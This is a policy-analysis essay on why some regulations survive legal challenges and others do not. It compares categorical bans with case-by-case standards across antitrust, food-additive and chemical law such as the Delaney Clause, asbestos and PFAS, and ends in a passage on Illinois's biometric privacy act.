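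Some statutes rule out challenges based on cost. The Supreme Court held in 2001 that the EPA may not consider costs when it sets national air-quality standards, because Congress told the agency to protect public health and did not mention expense. A power company can still challenge such a standard on other grounds, but it cannot win by showing that the standard costs too much. Congress protected the standards from that argument without banning anything, by limiting the reasons the agency could use.

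When a statute does require agencies to weigh costs and benefits, its wording affects how closely judges examine the agency's economic analysis. *Statutory Rulemaking Considerations and Judicial Review of Regulatory Impact Analysis*, by Bull and Ellig, covers 33 appeals court opinions from three decades. Courts examined the economics much more closely when the statute listed the specific costs and benefits to consider, or told the agency to choose a particular option, such as the least restrictive one. When the instructions were vaguer, for example to "consider" costs or to make rules "feasible", some judges were just as strict and others deferred almost completely.

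So precision can hurt a rule as well as help it. A precise ban gives a company little to argue about, but a precise list of factors an agency must weigh lets the company check whether the agency weighed each one. Bull and Ellig also found that agencies wrote more thorough analyses when a statute made specific demands and when they had already been through this kind of lawsuit, so some rules survived because of lawsuits over earlier ones.

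In an earlier review, the same two researchers found that courts rejected 57 percent of the challenges to agencies' economic analyses. When courts struck down part of a decision, 56 percent of the rulings suggested the agency had regulated too little, and 44 percent that it had regulated too much. Such a ruling can therefore lead to a stricter rule, so the number of these rulings does not measure how often industry wins.

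The most detailed statistical test is in Carrigan, Ellig and Xie's *Regulatory Impact Analysis and Litigation Risk* (2024). It covers 126 costly federal rules, proposed between 2008 and 2013, that imposed mandates or prohibitions. For 23 of them (18 percent), a court later struck down at least one section of the federal code that the rule had added or changed.

Trained evaluators had scored the quality of each rule's economic analysis from 0 to 20 and recorded whether the agency explained how the analysis shaped its decision. Agencies gave that explanation for 53 of the 126 rules. When they did, each additional point was associated with a 3.7 percentage point lower probability that a court would strike down part of the rule, but without an explanation, the quality of the analysis made no measurable difference in court.

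Carrigan and colleagues also found that when an analysis was very poor, courts were more likely to overturn the rule if the agency said it had relied on the analysis than if it had kept quiet. Judges probably examined the analysis because the agency had told them it mattered. This gives only limited support to the idea that arguments from evidence make rules vulnerable. The added risk was statistically clear only for analyses that scored five or less, when the average was 10.67, and few rules had analyses that poor. When the analysis was good, explaining its role helped the rule survive.

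Carrigan and colleagues also used more than twenty control variables, such as the number of public comments and the agency's ideology, to explain only 23 losses. A few unusual cases could therefore shift the results.

One of those controls records whether Congress had dictated the form of the regulation to the agency. It is the closest these studies come to measuring the form of rules. Rules whose form Congress had dictated were more likely to lose in court, and Carrigan and colleagues were not sure why. They suggest that companies with no way to fight the form might fight over something else, such as how strict the rule was. The variable does not record which form Congress chose, so the result does not count for or against categorical rules. It does make it harder to argue that a rule is safer when the legislature leaves the agency no choice of form.

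### Who gets sued, and who wins

These studies begin with cases in which somebody sued or with small sets of costly rules, so they don't show how much of a threat courts pose to regulation in general. Many lawyers once believed that businesses or environmental groups challenged 80 percent of the EPA's rules in court. In *Litigating EPA Rules*, Coglianese and Walters (2020) traced the figure to a rough guess by the agency's head, William Ruckelshaus. They compared fifty years of EPA rules with the appeals court decisions about them and found that courts reviewed and annulled the rules at "fairly modest" rates. The rules were "remarkably resistant to reversal", except perhaps in the last few years of that period. Coglianese and Walters credit the agency's staff, who seem to have learned early how to prepare for lawsuits.

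*Analyzing Major Rules in the Courts*, by Dimenstein, Goodson and Szeto, gives a much less favorable picture of the EPA. It checks which of the 1,870 major rules that federal agencies issued from 1996 to the end of the first Trump administration were challenged in court. Opponents challenged 76 percent of the EPA's major rules, which is close to Ruckelshaus's guess. Only 36 percent of the challenged EPA rules withstood review entirely.

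The two studies differ mostly in what they count. The EPA has issued tens of thousands of rules, most of them too small to be worth a lawsuit. Coglianese and Walters included them all, while Dimenstein and colleagues included only the big ones. The results also depend on the definition of a win: the EPA's success rate rises from 36 percent to just over 62 percent if mixed results count in the agency's favour, including cases where the court sent a rule back without cancelling it. An honest count can therefore show either that EPA rules usually stand or that they usually do not.

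Across all agencies, opponents challenged 397 of the 1,870 major rules. Courts had ruled on 320 of these and upheld 49 percent in full. About 163 rules, fewer than one in ten of the major rules issued, lost at least in part. Carrigan and colleagues found a rate twice as high because they left out rules about government spending, which rarely lead to lawsuits.

In interviews that Carrigan and colleagues describe, federal officials said that a rule's cost and the controversy around it decided whether anyone sued, and that the quality of the analysis had little effect. This suggests that a costly ban and a costly licensing scheme are both likely to end up in court.

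How rules fare in court also depends on the administration. Dimenstein and colleagues found that 63 percent of challenged Clinton-era rules withstood review entirely, against 31 percent from the first Trump administration. Many of the Trump administration's losses came when it tried to remove earlier rules. Brookings' *Trump's deregulatory efforts keep losing in court* counted one win and 18 losses or retreats in those cases, whereas agencies normally won about 69 percent of their cases. Opponents mostly argued that the agencies had not followed the procedures for changing a rule.

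These procedures protect existing regulations of either form. A government that wants to repeal one has to gather evidence, invite comments and defend its reasons in court. A statute alone lacks this protection, because Congress can repeal it without giving a reason. The procedures may partly explain why regulations that rest on case-by-case evidence last, and their effect is easy to miss when considering only whether a rule is a bright line.

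Most of these counts come from a period when judges deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute under the Chevron doctrine, which the Supreme Court ended in 2024. Broadly worded duties might be weakened most, since judges rather than agencies now decide what that wording means. But *Deference Realities* (2026), a study of agency litigation going back to 1875, raises the possibility that doctrines of deference never had much effect on who won.

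### Antitrust, where both forms apply

Antitrust law comes closer than any other field to a fair comparison, because American judges have long applied both forms under one statute. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract "in restraint of trade". Read literally, this would forbid almost any business agreement, so in 1911 the Supreme Court interpreted the law as covering only unreasonable restraints. *Disapproval of Quick-Look Approval* (2022) describes the two methods that courts then used for most of a century. Under the "per se" rule, courts treat certain practices, such as price-fixing by competitors, as unlawful without asking whether the particular agreement did harm. Under the "rule of reason", they assess the particular agreement.

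Carrier (2009), in *The Rule of Reason*, found that this case-by-case assessment was more structured than its reputation suggests. Courts followed a sequence of steps. The company or agency bringing the suit first has to show that the agreement harms competition. If it can, the defendant offers a justification, and the other side can reply that the agreement goes further than necessary. The court weighs harm against benefit only if the case gets past all these steps. Carrier's counts, which *Rule or Reason?* extends to 2021, show that this hardly ever happens.

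| Period | Rule-of-reason cases | Cases in which the court weighed harm against benefit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–1999 | 495 | 20 | 4.0% |
| 1999–2009 | 222 | 5 | 2.3% |
| 2009–2021 | 180 | 1 | 0.6% |
| All | 897 | 26 | 2.9% |

Most cases end at the first step, where the plaintiff must show enough harm to competition. Courts dismissed 84 percent of cases at this step in Carrier's first period and 97 percent in the second. Courts are supposed to weigh harm against benefit, but in practice the law places a heavy burden of proof on the plaintiff.

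The rule of reason has survived as a legal doctrine for more than a century without annulment or repeal, but it has become a weaker restraint on companies without any change in its wording. This outcome is hard to place among the five fates. It isn't quite non-enforcement, because the courts are applying the rule, and the rule's scope has grown. But a company planning a doubtful agreement would learn more from the 97 percent figure than from the text of the Act.

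By contrast, several of antitrust's categorical rules, the per se bans, did not last, though they had real force while in effect. In 1967 the Supreme Court banned manufacturers from limiting the territory in which a dealer could resell their goods, and it dropped the ban ten years later. A ban on maximum resale prices lasted from 1968 to 1997. The longest-lasting was the ban on minimum resale price maintenance, in which a manufacturer forbids shops to sell its goods below a certain price. The Court imposed it in *Dr. Miles Medical Co. v. John D. Park & Sons* in 1911, the year it also adopted the rule of reason, and dropped it in 2007, by five votes to four, in *Leegin Creative Leather Products v. PSKS*.

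The ban was narrower for 38 of those 96 years. Congress let states permit minimum resale prices from 1937, and many did, until Congress withdrew the permission in 1975. Maryland also passed a law in 2009 to keep the ban under state law, so it did not disappear everywhere in 2007. Researchers counting whether the ban had "survived" would get different answers in 1930, 1950, 1980 and 2010.

The per se rule at issue in *Leegin* had rested from the start on a prediction that minimum resale prices almost always harm competition, so examining individual cases would waste time. Economists had come to doubt this. A shop that spends money on trained staff may lose customers to a discounter that doesn't, and a minimum price can prevent that and encourage better service. The majority concluded that the practice did not harm competition often enough to justify a flat ban. The dissenters answered that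 the arguments on both sides were old and that nothing had changed enough to warrant overturning a rule that businesses had relied on for nearly a century.

The ban rested on a performance argument, which had the usual weakness of depending on evidence. When that evidence changed, the ban's bright-line form did not save it, although it may have delayed its end by several decades. The ban on price-fixing among competitors has the same form and has held, most likely because few economists defend price-fixing. The bans that fell all governed dealings between a manufacturer and its dealers, a subject on which economists changed their minds.

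Antitrust therefore does not support the simple version of the claim. Courts overturned several categorical bans and replaced them with case-by-case assessment. But per se rules restrained companies more effectively while they were in force. A shop that wanted to discount had a clear right to complain about a price floor in 2006, but in 2008 it had to get past a stage of the case at which almost all plaintiffs lose.

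### Selection effects

Even antitrust is not a controlled experiment, because judges reserved the per se rule for practices they already thought indefensible. If those bans had all survived, the form of the rule would not necessarily be the reason.

Legislatures do something similar, and a made-up example shows how far it can mislead. In the example, 100 technology laws are split evenly between subjects where almost everyone agrees and subjects where people disagree strongly. After 20 years, 90 percent of the laws on agreed subjects survive, compared with 40 percent of those on disputed subjects, whatever their form. Legislators write 40 of the laws on agreed subjects as categorical rules, but only 10 of those on disputed subjects. The rest use case-by-case assessment.

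Of the 50 categorical rules, 36 survive on agreed subjects and 4 on disputed ones, a rate of 80 percent. Of the 50 case-by-case assessments, 9 survive on agreed subjects and 16 on disputed ones, a rate of 50 percent. A researcher who compared the two rates might well attribute the 30-point gap to form, although form has no effect by construction. The gap disappears when the researcher compares the two forms separately on agreed and disputed subjects.

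Carrigan and colleagues noticed that courts had never overturned the federal limits on how many migratory birds a hunter may shoot. These limits are categorical, but they are also seldom controversial, so a dataset with many of them would make it look as if courts almost never overturn categorical rules.

The bias can also run the other way. Legislators sometimes choose a flat ban because a subject is so disputed that they don't trust a regulator to resist pressure. Bans would then face stronger opposition from the start, and a simple comparison would understate how much the categorical form helps a law last. In the made-up example, reversing the assignment gives survival rates of 50 percent for bans and 80 percent for case-by-case assessments. A raw count can't show which way the bias runs in the real world.

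Settlements also affect which disputes reach court. In *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984), George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued that people settle disputes with an obvious winner and litigate the close ones. Under their assumptions, each side wins about half of the cases that reach a judge, whether the law is generous or strict. This may partly explain why 49 percent of challenged major rules stood in full, although an agency cannot settle with every opponent of a national rule. A clear ban might prevent nine lawsuits in ten and still lose half of the rest, so its record in court would look no better than that of a vague duty that everybody sued over.

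Better comparisons keep the subject the same while the form of the rule changes, as when Montana replaced a reasonable-speed rule with a fixed limit, or when the law on resale prices moved from a flat ban to the rule of reason. Such cases are few, and each has its own history. For a larger test, researchers could start with Brenner and Fazekas's amendment dates for more than 2,500 laws and add each law's form and, as a measure of agreement, the margin by which parliament passed it. They could then check whether bans still lasted longer among laws that passed by similar votes.

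## Chemicals: bans by class against proof for each substance

Chemical law allows that kind of comparison because regulators have tackled the same harm, often cancer, both by banning whole classes of substances and by asking for proof about each one. The records are also long. A US ban on cancer-causing food additives dates from 1958 and is still law, although Congress has several times removed important substances from its scope. Most of a 1989 US ban on asbestos products lasted two years.

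### The Delaney Clause

In the 1950s the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed food to contain small amounts of Aramite, a pesticide known to cause cancer. James Delaney, a congressman from New York, complained that the decision had opened a door that should be "slammed shut and locked". Congress did not pass his bill, but it put its central provision into the Food Additives Amendment of 1958, according to the federal appeals court decision *Les v. Reilly* (9th Cir. 1992).

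Under the Delaney Clause, officials may not find an additive safe if it causes cancer in people or animals. Congress passed a nearly identical clause for dyes in 1960. Officials still judge whether a test was appropriate and whether it showed cancer. Once they conclude that it did, the dose and benefits no longer matter.

In 1960 Arthur Flemming, the health secretary, gave Congress the main justification for the ban. He argued that nobody could say how much of a cancer-causing substance was safe, so officials had no basis for allowing any. His argument depended on the state of the science, and he promised to come back to Congress if the science changed.

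The class had gaps from the start, because Congress did not count an ingredient as an additive if experts generally recognised it as safe. Ingredients in use before 1958 could qualify for this exception through long experience instead of laboratory tests. In 1962 Congress also exempted drugs for farm animals if approved tests found no residue in the meat.

### Saccharin

In March 1977 the FDA proposed to ban saccharin because a study had found more cancer in rats that ate it. Saccharin was then the only artificial sweetener on the US market, and dieters and people with diabetes protested. In *Public Law 95-203* (1977), Congress delayed any ban for 18 months and required a warning label.

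Congress then kept renewing the moratorium. *An Act to amend the Saccharin Study and Labeling Act* (1980) extended it to June 1981, and *Public Law 99-46* (1985) to May 1987. The FDA withdrew its proposal in 1991 after new studies, and Congress ended the warning label in December 2000, as Food Engineering's *Congress clears saccharin* (2003) reported.

Among the five fates, this comes closest to postponement, because Congress repeatedly delayed the ban on saccharin and left the clause itself unchanged. The delays probably helped the clause last. Once saccharin was protected from the ban, its millions of users had no reason to attack the general rule. Delaying a ban also took an act of Congress, and few additives are popular enough to get one.

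### Risks too small to matter

The next challenge came from the FDA itself, which in 1986 approved two cosmetic dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, although both had caused cancer in laboratory animals. A panel of government scientists had put the lifetime cancer risk to users at no more than one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in nine million for the red. The FDA argued that the law allows trivial matters to be disregarded, a doctrine lawyers call *de minimis*, and proposed to ignore any lifetime risk below one in a million.

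In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit ruled against the FDA over two dyes, one red and one orange, although it accepted the estimates of their cancer risks and called those risks trivial. Even if all 240 million Americans of the time had faced the worst-case risk from the red dye, it would have caused about 27 cancers over their lifetimes. The orange dye would almost certainly have caused none. The court held that the law allowed no exception for trivial risks, because Congress had given officials discretion over every other hazard of dyes but withheld it for cancer.

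The FDA also tried to redefine the category by arguing that a dye did not "induce cancer" in the legal sense if the risk to people was negligible, even if animals had developed tumours. The court rejected that too. Judge Williams, who wrote the opinion, suggested that Congress might have wanted an absolute rule because the public was alarmed about cancer, dyes seemed to have little value, and Congress could correct any mistake. He wrote that the moment for a correction "may well have arrived", but that the court "cannot provide the desired escape".

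Williams also saw that the clause could make products more dangerous, because it covered only cancer and left other hazards to an ordinary safety assessment. A lipstick maker who could not use a dye with a one-in-20-million cancer risk might switch to one that was toxic in some other way and carried twice the risk.

Officials had more success in keeping case-by-case judgment over what counted as the additive. The FDA approved another dye, Green No. 5, that contained traces of a cancer-causing impurity, because the dye as a whole had not caused cancer in animals. A different appeals court upheld that decision in 1984.

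### Pesticides leave the ban

The EPA tried the same argument with pesticides. In 1988 it listed four of them, benomyl, mancozeb, phosmet and trifluralin, as causes of cancer but let farmers keep using them because it considered the risk negligible. The Ninth Circuit held in *Les v. Reilly* that the EPA could not make this exception.

The ruling exposed an odd boundary between raw and processed food. The EPA could weigh a pesticide's benefits against its cancer risk and permit some residue on raw food, but the same residue became a forbidden additive if processing concentrated it above the raw-food limit. Drying four pounds of grapes, for example, leaves roughly one pound of raisins. If all the residue stays on the fruit, someone who eats the raisins swallows as much pesticide as someone who eats the grapes, but the concentration is about four times as high.

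The Supreme Court declined to intervene, and EPA officials said at least 32 pesticides might have to be withdrawn, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices*. William Reilly, a former head of the EPA, warned that farmers might replace low-risk pesticides with more harmful ones. Pesticide uses on raw food were also at risk, because the EPA had a policy of withdrawing a pesticide's raw-food limit when it withdrew the limit for processed food.

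Farmers, food processors and chemical companies now had a strong reason to lobby. In the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, Congress changed the definitions so that pesticide residues no longer counted as food additives. The clause still applied to every other additive. Congress did not repeal it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Pesticide Legislation* explains, although many reports at the time said it had.

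Environmental and consumer groups also supported the new law because they gained stronger protections in return. The EPA had to find a "reasonable certainty of no harm" before it allowed a residue on any food, raw or processed. It had to add up people's exposure from food and other sources, consider infants and children, and review all existing limits within ten years. Congress also sharply restricted the EPA's power to excuse a risk because a pesticide was useful. The new test was a case-by-case assessment rather than a ban like the Delaney Clause, but for raw food it was in some ways stricter than the old test.

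The ban therefore no longer covered a large class of substances, but it had given environmental groups a strong bargaining position. Without *Les v. Reilly*, the industry could have accepted the EPA's negligible-risk policy and would have had less need for a deal.

### Red No. 3

Officials can leave a clear prohibition unused for decades, as they did with the dye Red No. 3. The US government first approved it in 1907, and the FDA listed it permanently for food in 1969. In 1990 the FDA ended its use in cosmetics because male rats that ate large amounts had developed thyroid tumours, but it continued to allow the dye in food for more than three decades.

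In 2022 the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, and more than twenty other petitioners asked the FDA to apply the clause to food. The FDA missed its 180-day deadline to respond, and the group complained in a letter two years later (Center for Science in the Public Interest, 2024). The FDA revoked the dye's approval in January 2025, and the group's president criticized the delay (Roll Call, *FDA moves to ban Red Dye No. 3*, 2025).

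In its order in the Federal Register (2025), the FDA concluded that Red No. 3 met the ordinary safety standard. The tumours in male rats came from a hormonal mechanism to which rodents are far more sensitive than people, and the dye did not cause cancer in female rats, mice, gerbils or dogs. The dose that had no thyroid effect in the rats was more than 140 times the highest exposure the FDA estimated for people. Companies raised these points in their comments, and the FDA agreed with most of them but replied that it had no discretion.

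The FDA had also used the clause in 2018, against several synthetic flavours (FDA, 2025). But a company could still delay an order by filing a formal objection, which automatically suspended it. Micro-Tracers, which uses the dye to check that medicines are evenly mixed into animal feed, did this. The FDA later rejected the objection and confirmed that the revocation takes effect for food on 15 January 2027 and for swallowed medicines a year later, according to The Daily Intake's *FDA Denies Request for Public Hearing on Repeal of Authorizations*. The FDA (2025) asked manufacturers in a letter to stop using the dye sooner.

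Critics in the industry reasonably complain that the clause stops the FDA from considering all the science, as an article in Food Safety Magazine (2025) argues. Flemming's reason for the ban, that nobody could identify a safe dose, no longer holds for a substance like Red No. 3, whose effect on rats scientists largely understand. Supporters argue that a dye that only improves the look of a cake isn't worth any cancer risk, and that people would rather not have to trust somebody's estimate of how small the risk is. Congress also heard this argument in 1960, and it does not depend on laboratory results.

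In 68 years no court has struck down the Delaney Clause and Congress has not repealed it. But Congress has narrowed it for animal drugs and pesticides and suspended it for saccharin, and the FDA failed to enforce it against Red No. 3 in food. A bill in Congress, the *FDA Review and Evaluation for Safe, Healthy and Affordable Foods Act* (2026), would exclude "common food ingredients" from the definition of a food additive. The New Lede's *An industry-backed "Trojan horse" bill would trample state food safety laws* (2026) describes these as ingredients that people ate or sold as food by 1 January 1958. Like the 1996 law on pesticides, the bill would change what the clause covers without changing its wording.

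### Asbestos

The asbestos ban was also a categorical rule, but the EPA wrote it rather than Congress. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let the agency restrict chemicals that posed an "unreasonable risk" and told it to choose the "least burdensome" way to deal with the risk. The EPA began work on asbestos in 1979 and, after gathering evidence, banned 27 kinds of product in 1989, covering almost every use.

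Manufacturers sued, and in 1991 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, overturned most of the rule in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. The judges accepted that asbestos was dangerous, but held that the EPA had not shown a ban was the least burdensome choice because it had not analysed milder options, such as warning labels or respirators for workers.

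They also objected to the results for particular products. Masur and Posner defend the judgment using the EPA's own estimates, some of which appear below.

| Product | Cost of the ban | Lives saved | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes for new cars | $13.0 million | 19.68 | $0.7 million |
| Roof and other coatings | $46.3 million | 3.33 | $13.9 million |
| Pipe | $128.0 million | 4.38 | $29.2 million |
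| Shingles | $23.6 million | 0.32 | $73.7 million |
| All 27 products | $458.9 million | 202 | $2.3 million |

In the 1980s and 1990s the EPA valued a life at roughly $5 million when it assessed other rules. By that measure the ban as a whole was worth its cost, but the bans on coatings, pipe and shingles were not. Those three accounted for 43 percent of the cost and 4 percent of the lives saved. Without them, the rule would have saved about 194 lives at $1.3 million each.

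Another weakness was that the EPA left two risks from substitutes out of its totals. It had credible evidence that replacement linings might work badly in brakes designed for asbestos. It also acknowledged that workers who made PVC pipe, the main alternative to asbestos pipe, faced a cancer risk that was perhaps as large. Judge Williams saw the same problem in the Delaney Clause, but the court in that case had no power to act on it.

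Most scholars condemned the Fifth Circuit for overriding experts. Masur and Posner reply that the judges needed only "simple logic and even simpler arithmetic" to find the EPA's errors. They concede that the 1976 Act did not clearly require a formal cost-benefit analysis, and that nobody can expect an agency to find the best of all possible options. But the EPA had not analysed even one alternative.

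Masur and Posner's defence of the ruling is persuasive on pipe and shingles but less so on the remedy. As they acknowledge, the court could have sent the rule back and left it in force while the EPA repaired it. The EPA's figures also covered only fatal cancers among workers and stopped at the year 2000. Masur and Posner think a fuller count could have either strengthened or weakened the case for the ban. But asbestos cancers usually take decades to appear, so the cut-off may have left out many of the deaths the ban would have prevented.

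The part of the asbestos ban that survived covered new uses and five products that had already left the market. The EPA did not revise the rest. For the next 25 years it did not use this power to ban any chemical already on sale, and asbestos became the standard example of the law's failure to control even a well-known carcinogen.

In both the Delaney and asbestos judgments, the judges held an agency to the words Congress had written, though one court insisted on a ban and the other overturned one. Congress wanted no weighing of cancer risks in food and a good deal of weighing for industrial chemicals. The dye ban rested on a finding that rats had developed tumours, while the asbestos ban rested on a long calculation that could be challenged at many points. Both rules were bans, so the difference in outcome came from what the FDA and the EPA had to prove.

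In 2016 Congress amended the 1976 Act, deleting the "least burdensome" requirement and telling the EPA to decide whether a risk is unreasonable without considering cost. The EPA now considers cost only when choosing how to remove the risk. In March 2024 it used its new powers to ban chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that companies still imported. It set deadlines of November 2024 for replacement car brakes and May 2026 for most sheet gaskets, and gave some chlorine plants up to 12 years to convert.

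Industry groups sued again, as did campaigners who thought the ban too weak, and the cases went to the Fifth Circuit. In June 2025 the EPA, under a new administration, told the court that it would reconsider the rule, which would have taken about 30 months. In July, after protests, it dropped the plan and resumed defending the ban. The 2024 rule should be easier to defend than its predecessor because it is much narrower, covering only a handful of remaining uses. It is also helped by a 2016 law that passed with large majorities in both parties, partly because of what had happened in 1991.

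### Close relatives

A ban on one chemical leaves similar chemicals on the market. Companies looking for a replacement usually want something that works the same way in the factory, and a molecule with nearly the same structure often does, but it may also have the same effects in the body.

Bisphenol A (BPA) is used in hard plastic, the linings of food cans and the coating on till receipts, and it can mimic the hormone oestrogen. Public concern grew in the late 2000s, and the European Union banned BPA from babies' bottles in 2011. Many manufacturers switched to bisphenol S (BPS) and labelled their products "BPA-free". BPS differs from BPA in the small group of atoms that joins the two halves of the molecule. In 2015 Johanna Rochester and Ashley Bolden reviewed 32 studies of BPS and a similar compound, BPF, and found both about as hormonally active as BPA. Most of the studies were done on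 cells in the laboratory, so they give reason for concern but do not measure how many people BPS has harmed.

In 2012 the FDA stopped permitting BPA in babies' bottles and toddlers' cups because manufacturers had already stopped using it in them. The agency did not find that the use was unsafe. The rule was easy to keep because no company was left to oppose it.

European regulators then tried to cover chemicals related to BPA. When the EU restricted BPA in receipts from 2020, much of the paper industry switched to BPS, another bisphenol. A 2024 EU regulation on materials that touch food covers BPA and any other bisphenol that the EU has formally classified as toxic to reproduction, cancer-causing, mutagenic or hormone-disrupting, including BPS. A new bisphenol stays legal under this regulation until somebody gathers enough evidence to classify it.

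The Delaney Clause has the same limitation. It bans a class of effects, so it also covers a close relative of a banned substance if that relative causes cancer, but regulators have to wait for animal tests to find out whether it does. A class defined by structure works faster because a chemist can tell from the formula whether a substance belongs, but it also includes substances that may be harmless.

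### PFAS as one class

The dispute over whether to regulate chemicals by class or one at a time is sharpest for PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances). In these chemicals, fluorine atoms replace some or all of the hydrogen atoms attached to carbon. The extremely strong bond between carbon and fluorine makes PFAS resistant to water, grease and heat, and it also means that most of them either last for a very long time or break down into other PFAS that do.

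Regulators began with single substances. Companies phased out PFOS and PFOA, which have eight-carbon chains, after researchers found them in people's blood around the world and linked PFOA to kidney cancer and other diseases. One replacement for PFOA, known as GenX, was later found in drinking water in North Carolina. Other companies switched to chemicals with six-carbon chains, some of which break down into PFHxA, which the EU restricted in 2024. Each restriction took years, and by then the industry had moved on to a related chemical.

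In April 2024 the EPA set the first national limits on PFAS in US drinking water. It allowed 4 parts per trillion each of PFOA and PFOS, and 10 each of GenX, PFHxS and PFNA. For mixtures it used a hazard index, which adds up each chemical's concentration as a fraction of the level the EPA considers safe. The index covers GenX, PFHxS and PFNA, which each have a safe level of 10, and PFBS, which has a safe level of 2,000. Water with 8 parts per trillion of GenX, 7 of PFHxS and 400 of PFBS has an index of 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.2 = 1.7. The limit is 1, so the water fails, although no chemical in it exceeds its own safe level.

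This was a careful, substance-by-substance approach with an allowance for combinations. In May 2025 the EPA announced that it would keep the limits for PFOA and PFOS but delay compliance from 2029 to 2031, and that it would drop the other limits and the index for combinations. In September it asked a federal appeals court to annul those parts. Because each substance had its own limit, the EPA could propose to drop some and keep the rest. One obstacle unrelated to the rule's form is the Safe Drinking Water Act, which requires any revised limit to protect health at least as well as the old one.

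Some states have banned PFAS as a class from products. Maine passed the first such law in 2021. It banned all products containing deliberately added PFAS from 2030, unless the use was "currently unavoidable". In 2023 Minnesota passed a law banning PFAS in eleven types of product, including cookware, carpets and cosmetics, from January 2025, and in nearly all other products from 2032. Both states define PFAS as any substance with at least one fully fluorinated carbon atom.

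These laws have also changed. In 2024 Maine moved its general deadline to 2032 and exempted several categories of products, including medical devices, motor vehicles and semiconductors. Minnesota exempted children's off-road vehicles in 2025, after its ban on PFAS in children's products unexpectedly stopped dealers from selling them. But Minnesota's cookware ban took effect on time, and a federal judge refused to suspend it when manufacturers sued. Unlike the EPA, which removed chemicals, the state legislatures exempted particular products and kept the whole chemical class.

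Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden proposed the broadest PFAS ban in January 2023. It would cover more than 10,000 substances across the EU's single market, with temporary exemptions where no alternative exists. The European Chemicals Agency received more than 5,600 comments. A revised proposal in August 2025 added an option to let some industries, such as chipmakers, continue using PFAS if they control emissions. The agency scheduled its committees' evaluation for 2026, after which the European Commission has to draft a law and the member states have to vote on it. Almost four years later, the proposal is still not law, so nobody can say whether the ban would last. Many industries oppose a ban this broad, and they have had plenty of time to ask for exceptions.

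### Ten thousand different dangers

The main scientific objection to banning PFAS as a class is that the term describes a chemical structure, not a level of danger. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose 2021 definition many regulators use, cautioned that the term does not indicate whether a substance is harmful. By the EPA's figures, it takes 200 times as much PFBS as GenX to raise the same concern. Fluoropolymers, such as the non-stick coating on a frying pan, have molecules too large to pass easily into cells, and surgeons implant them in patients. In 2022 Janet Anderson and colleagues reported that most of a panel of experts thought it wrong to assume that all PFAS are equally toxic, or to group them for health assessments only because they persist.

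Supporters of a class ban mostly accept that toxicity varies within the class. In 2020 Carol Kwiatkowski and colleagues argued for managing PFAS as a class anyway, because the substances persist, many of them accumulate, and those that scientists have studied tend to be harmful. Suppose a factory releases one tonne of a chemical a year. If half the amount in the environment breaks down each year, the total never exceeds about 1.4 tonnes. If half takes a century to break down, 42 tonnes will have built up after 50 years and the total will still be rising. If the chemical then turns out to be toxic, closing the factory won't remove what has already built up.

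The other reply is that evaluating substances one at a time would take decades. The 2016 law requires the EPA to have at least 20 chemicals under evaluation at once and gives it about three years for each. About 600 PFAS are in commercial use in the United States. If the EPA evaluated only these, 20 at a time, and took three years for each, it would need about 90 years.

Supporters of including fluoropolymers in a class ban point to pollution from manufacturing rather than to finished products such as frying pans. Manufacturers have long used smaller PFAS, including PFOA, to make fluoropolymers, and some of these chemicals escaped into rivers and air. That is a good reason to control the factories but a weaker reason to ban a fluoropolymer heart patch. A rule that treated the two alike would be over-inclusive and would give patients and surgeons a grievance.

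Persistence has one advantage over toxicity as a reason for a ban. A new toxicity study could clear a substance, as the research on Red No. 3 did scientifically but not legally, whereas the strength of the carbon-fluorine bond will not change. A company cannot refute the persistence argument with tests on rats, but the argument could weaken if engineers found a cheap way to destroy PFAS in soil and water.

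The objection is stronger against a ban without exceptions than against the laws that states have passed. Maine and Minnesota let companies apply to keep a use that is essential to health, safety or the functioning of society and has no reasonable alternative. The states assess each case separately, but the company has to prove that people need the product, and it cannot get an exemption by showing that its particular PFAS is less toxic than the others.

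## Biometric data and face recognition

In 2008 Illinois passed a privacy law for biometric data, which are bodily measurements that can identify a person. Its legislators reasoned, much as in the persistence argument against PFAS, that people can replace a leaked Social Security number but not a face, and better scanners won't change that. The law still stands, although its penalties are now much smaller. Bans on police face recognition, which many supporters justified by citing its errors, have a more mixed record.

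### What the Illinois act covers

Illinois's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) covers fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of the retina, the iris, or the shape of a hand or face. In the original bill, legislators mentioned trials of "Pay By Touch", a system that let shoppers pay with a finger at grocery stores and other places. The company behind it was collapsing at the time, so its customers had reason to wonder who would get their fingerprints.

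Before a company collects biometric data, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a signed release. This rule allows scanning but is still categorical, because it applies however well the scanner works. Companies may not sell the data or otherwise profit from them, even with consent. For storage, the act imposes a duty of care, requiring companies to protect the data to the "reasonable standard of care" in their industry.

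The exceptions are also mostly defined by category. The act leaves out government agencies and their contractors, banks already covered by a federal financial privacy law, photographs, and data that health providers collect from patients. These exemptions removed some of the most likely opponents, but they also mean that the act doesn't restrict police face recognition. Companies still dispute what the exemptions cover. An eyewear company has relied on the health-care exemption to defend its website's virtual try-on tool, and a federal appeals court wants more evidence before deciding whether it applies, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Revives BIPA Suit Over Virtual Try-On Tool*.

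Complying with the law costs companies little, and an employer can even make signing the release a condition of the job. Companies that use a proper form therefore have little reason to fight the law, and the pressure to change it has come mostly from companies that failed to use one.

### No proof of harm

In 2014 Alexander Rosenbach, aged 14, had to scan his thumb to collect a season pass on a school trip to the Six Flags amusement park in Gurnee, Illinois. According to his mother, nobody gave the family written notice or asked for a release. He never went back, but the park kept the data. When his mother sued on his behalf, Six Flags argued that he had suffered no injury, and an appeals court agreed that a merely "technical" breach was not enough.

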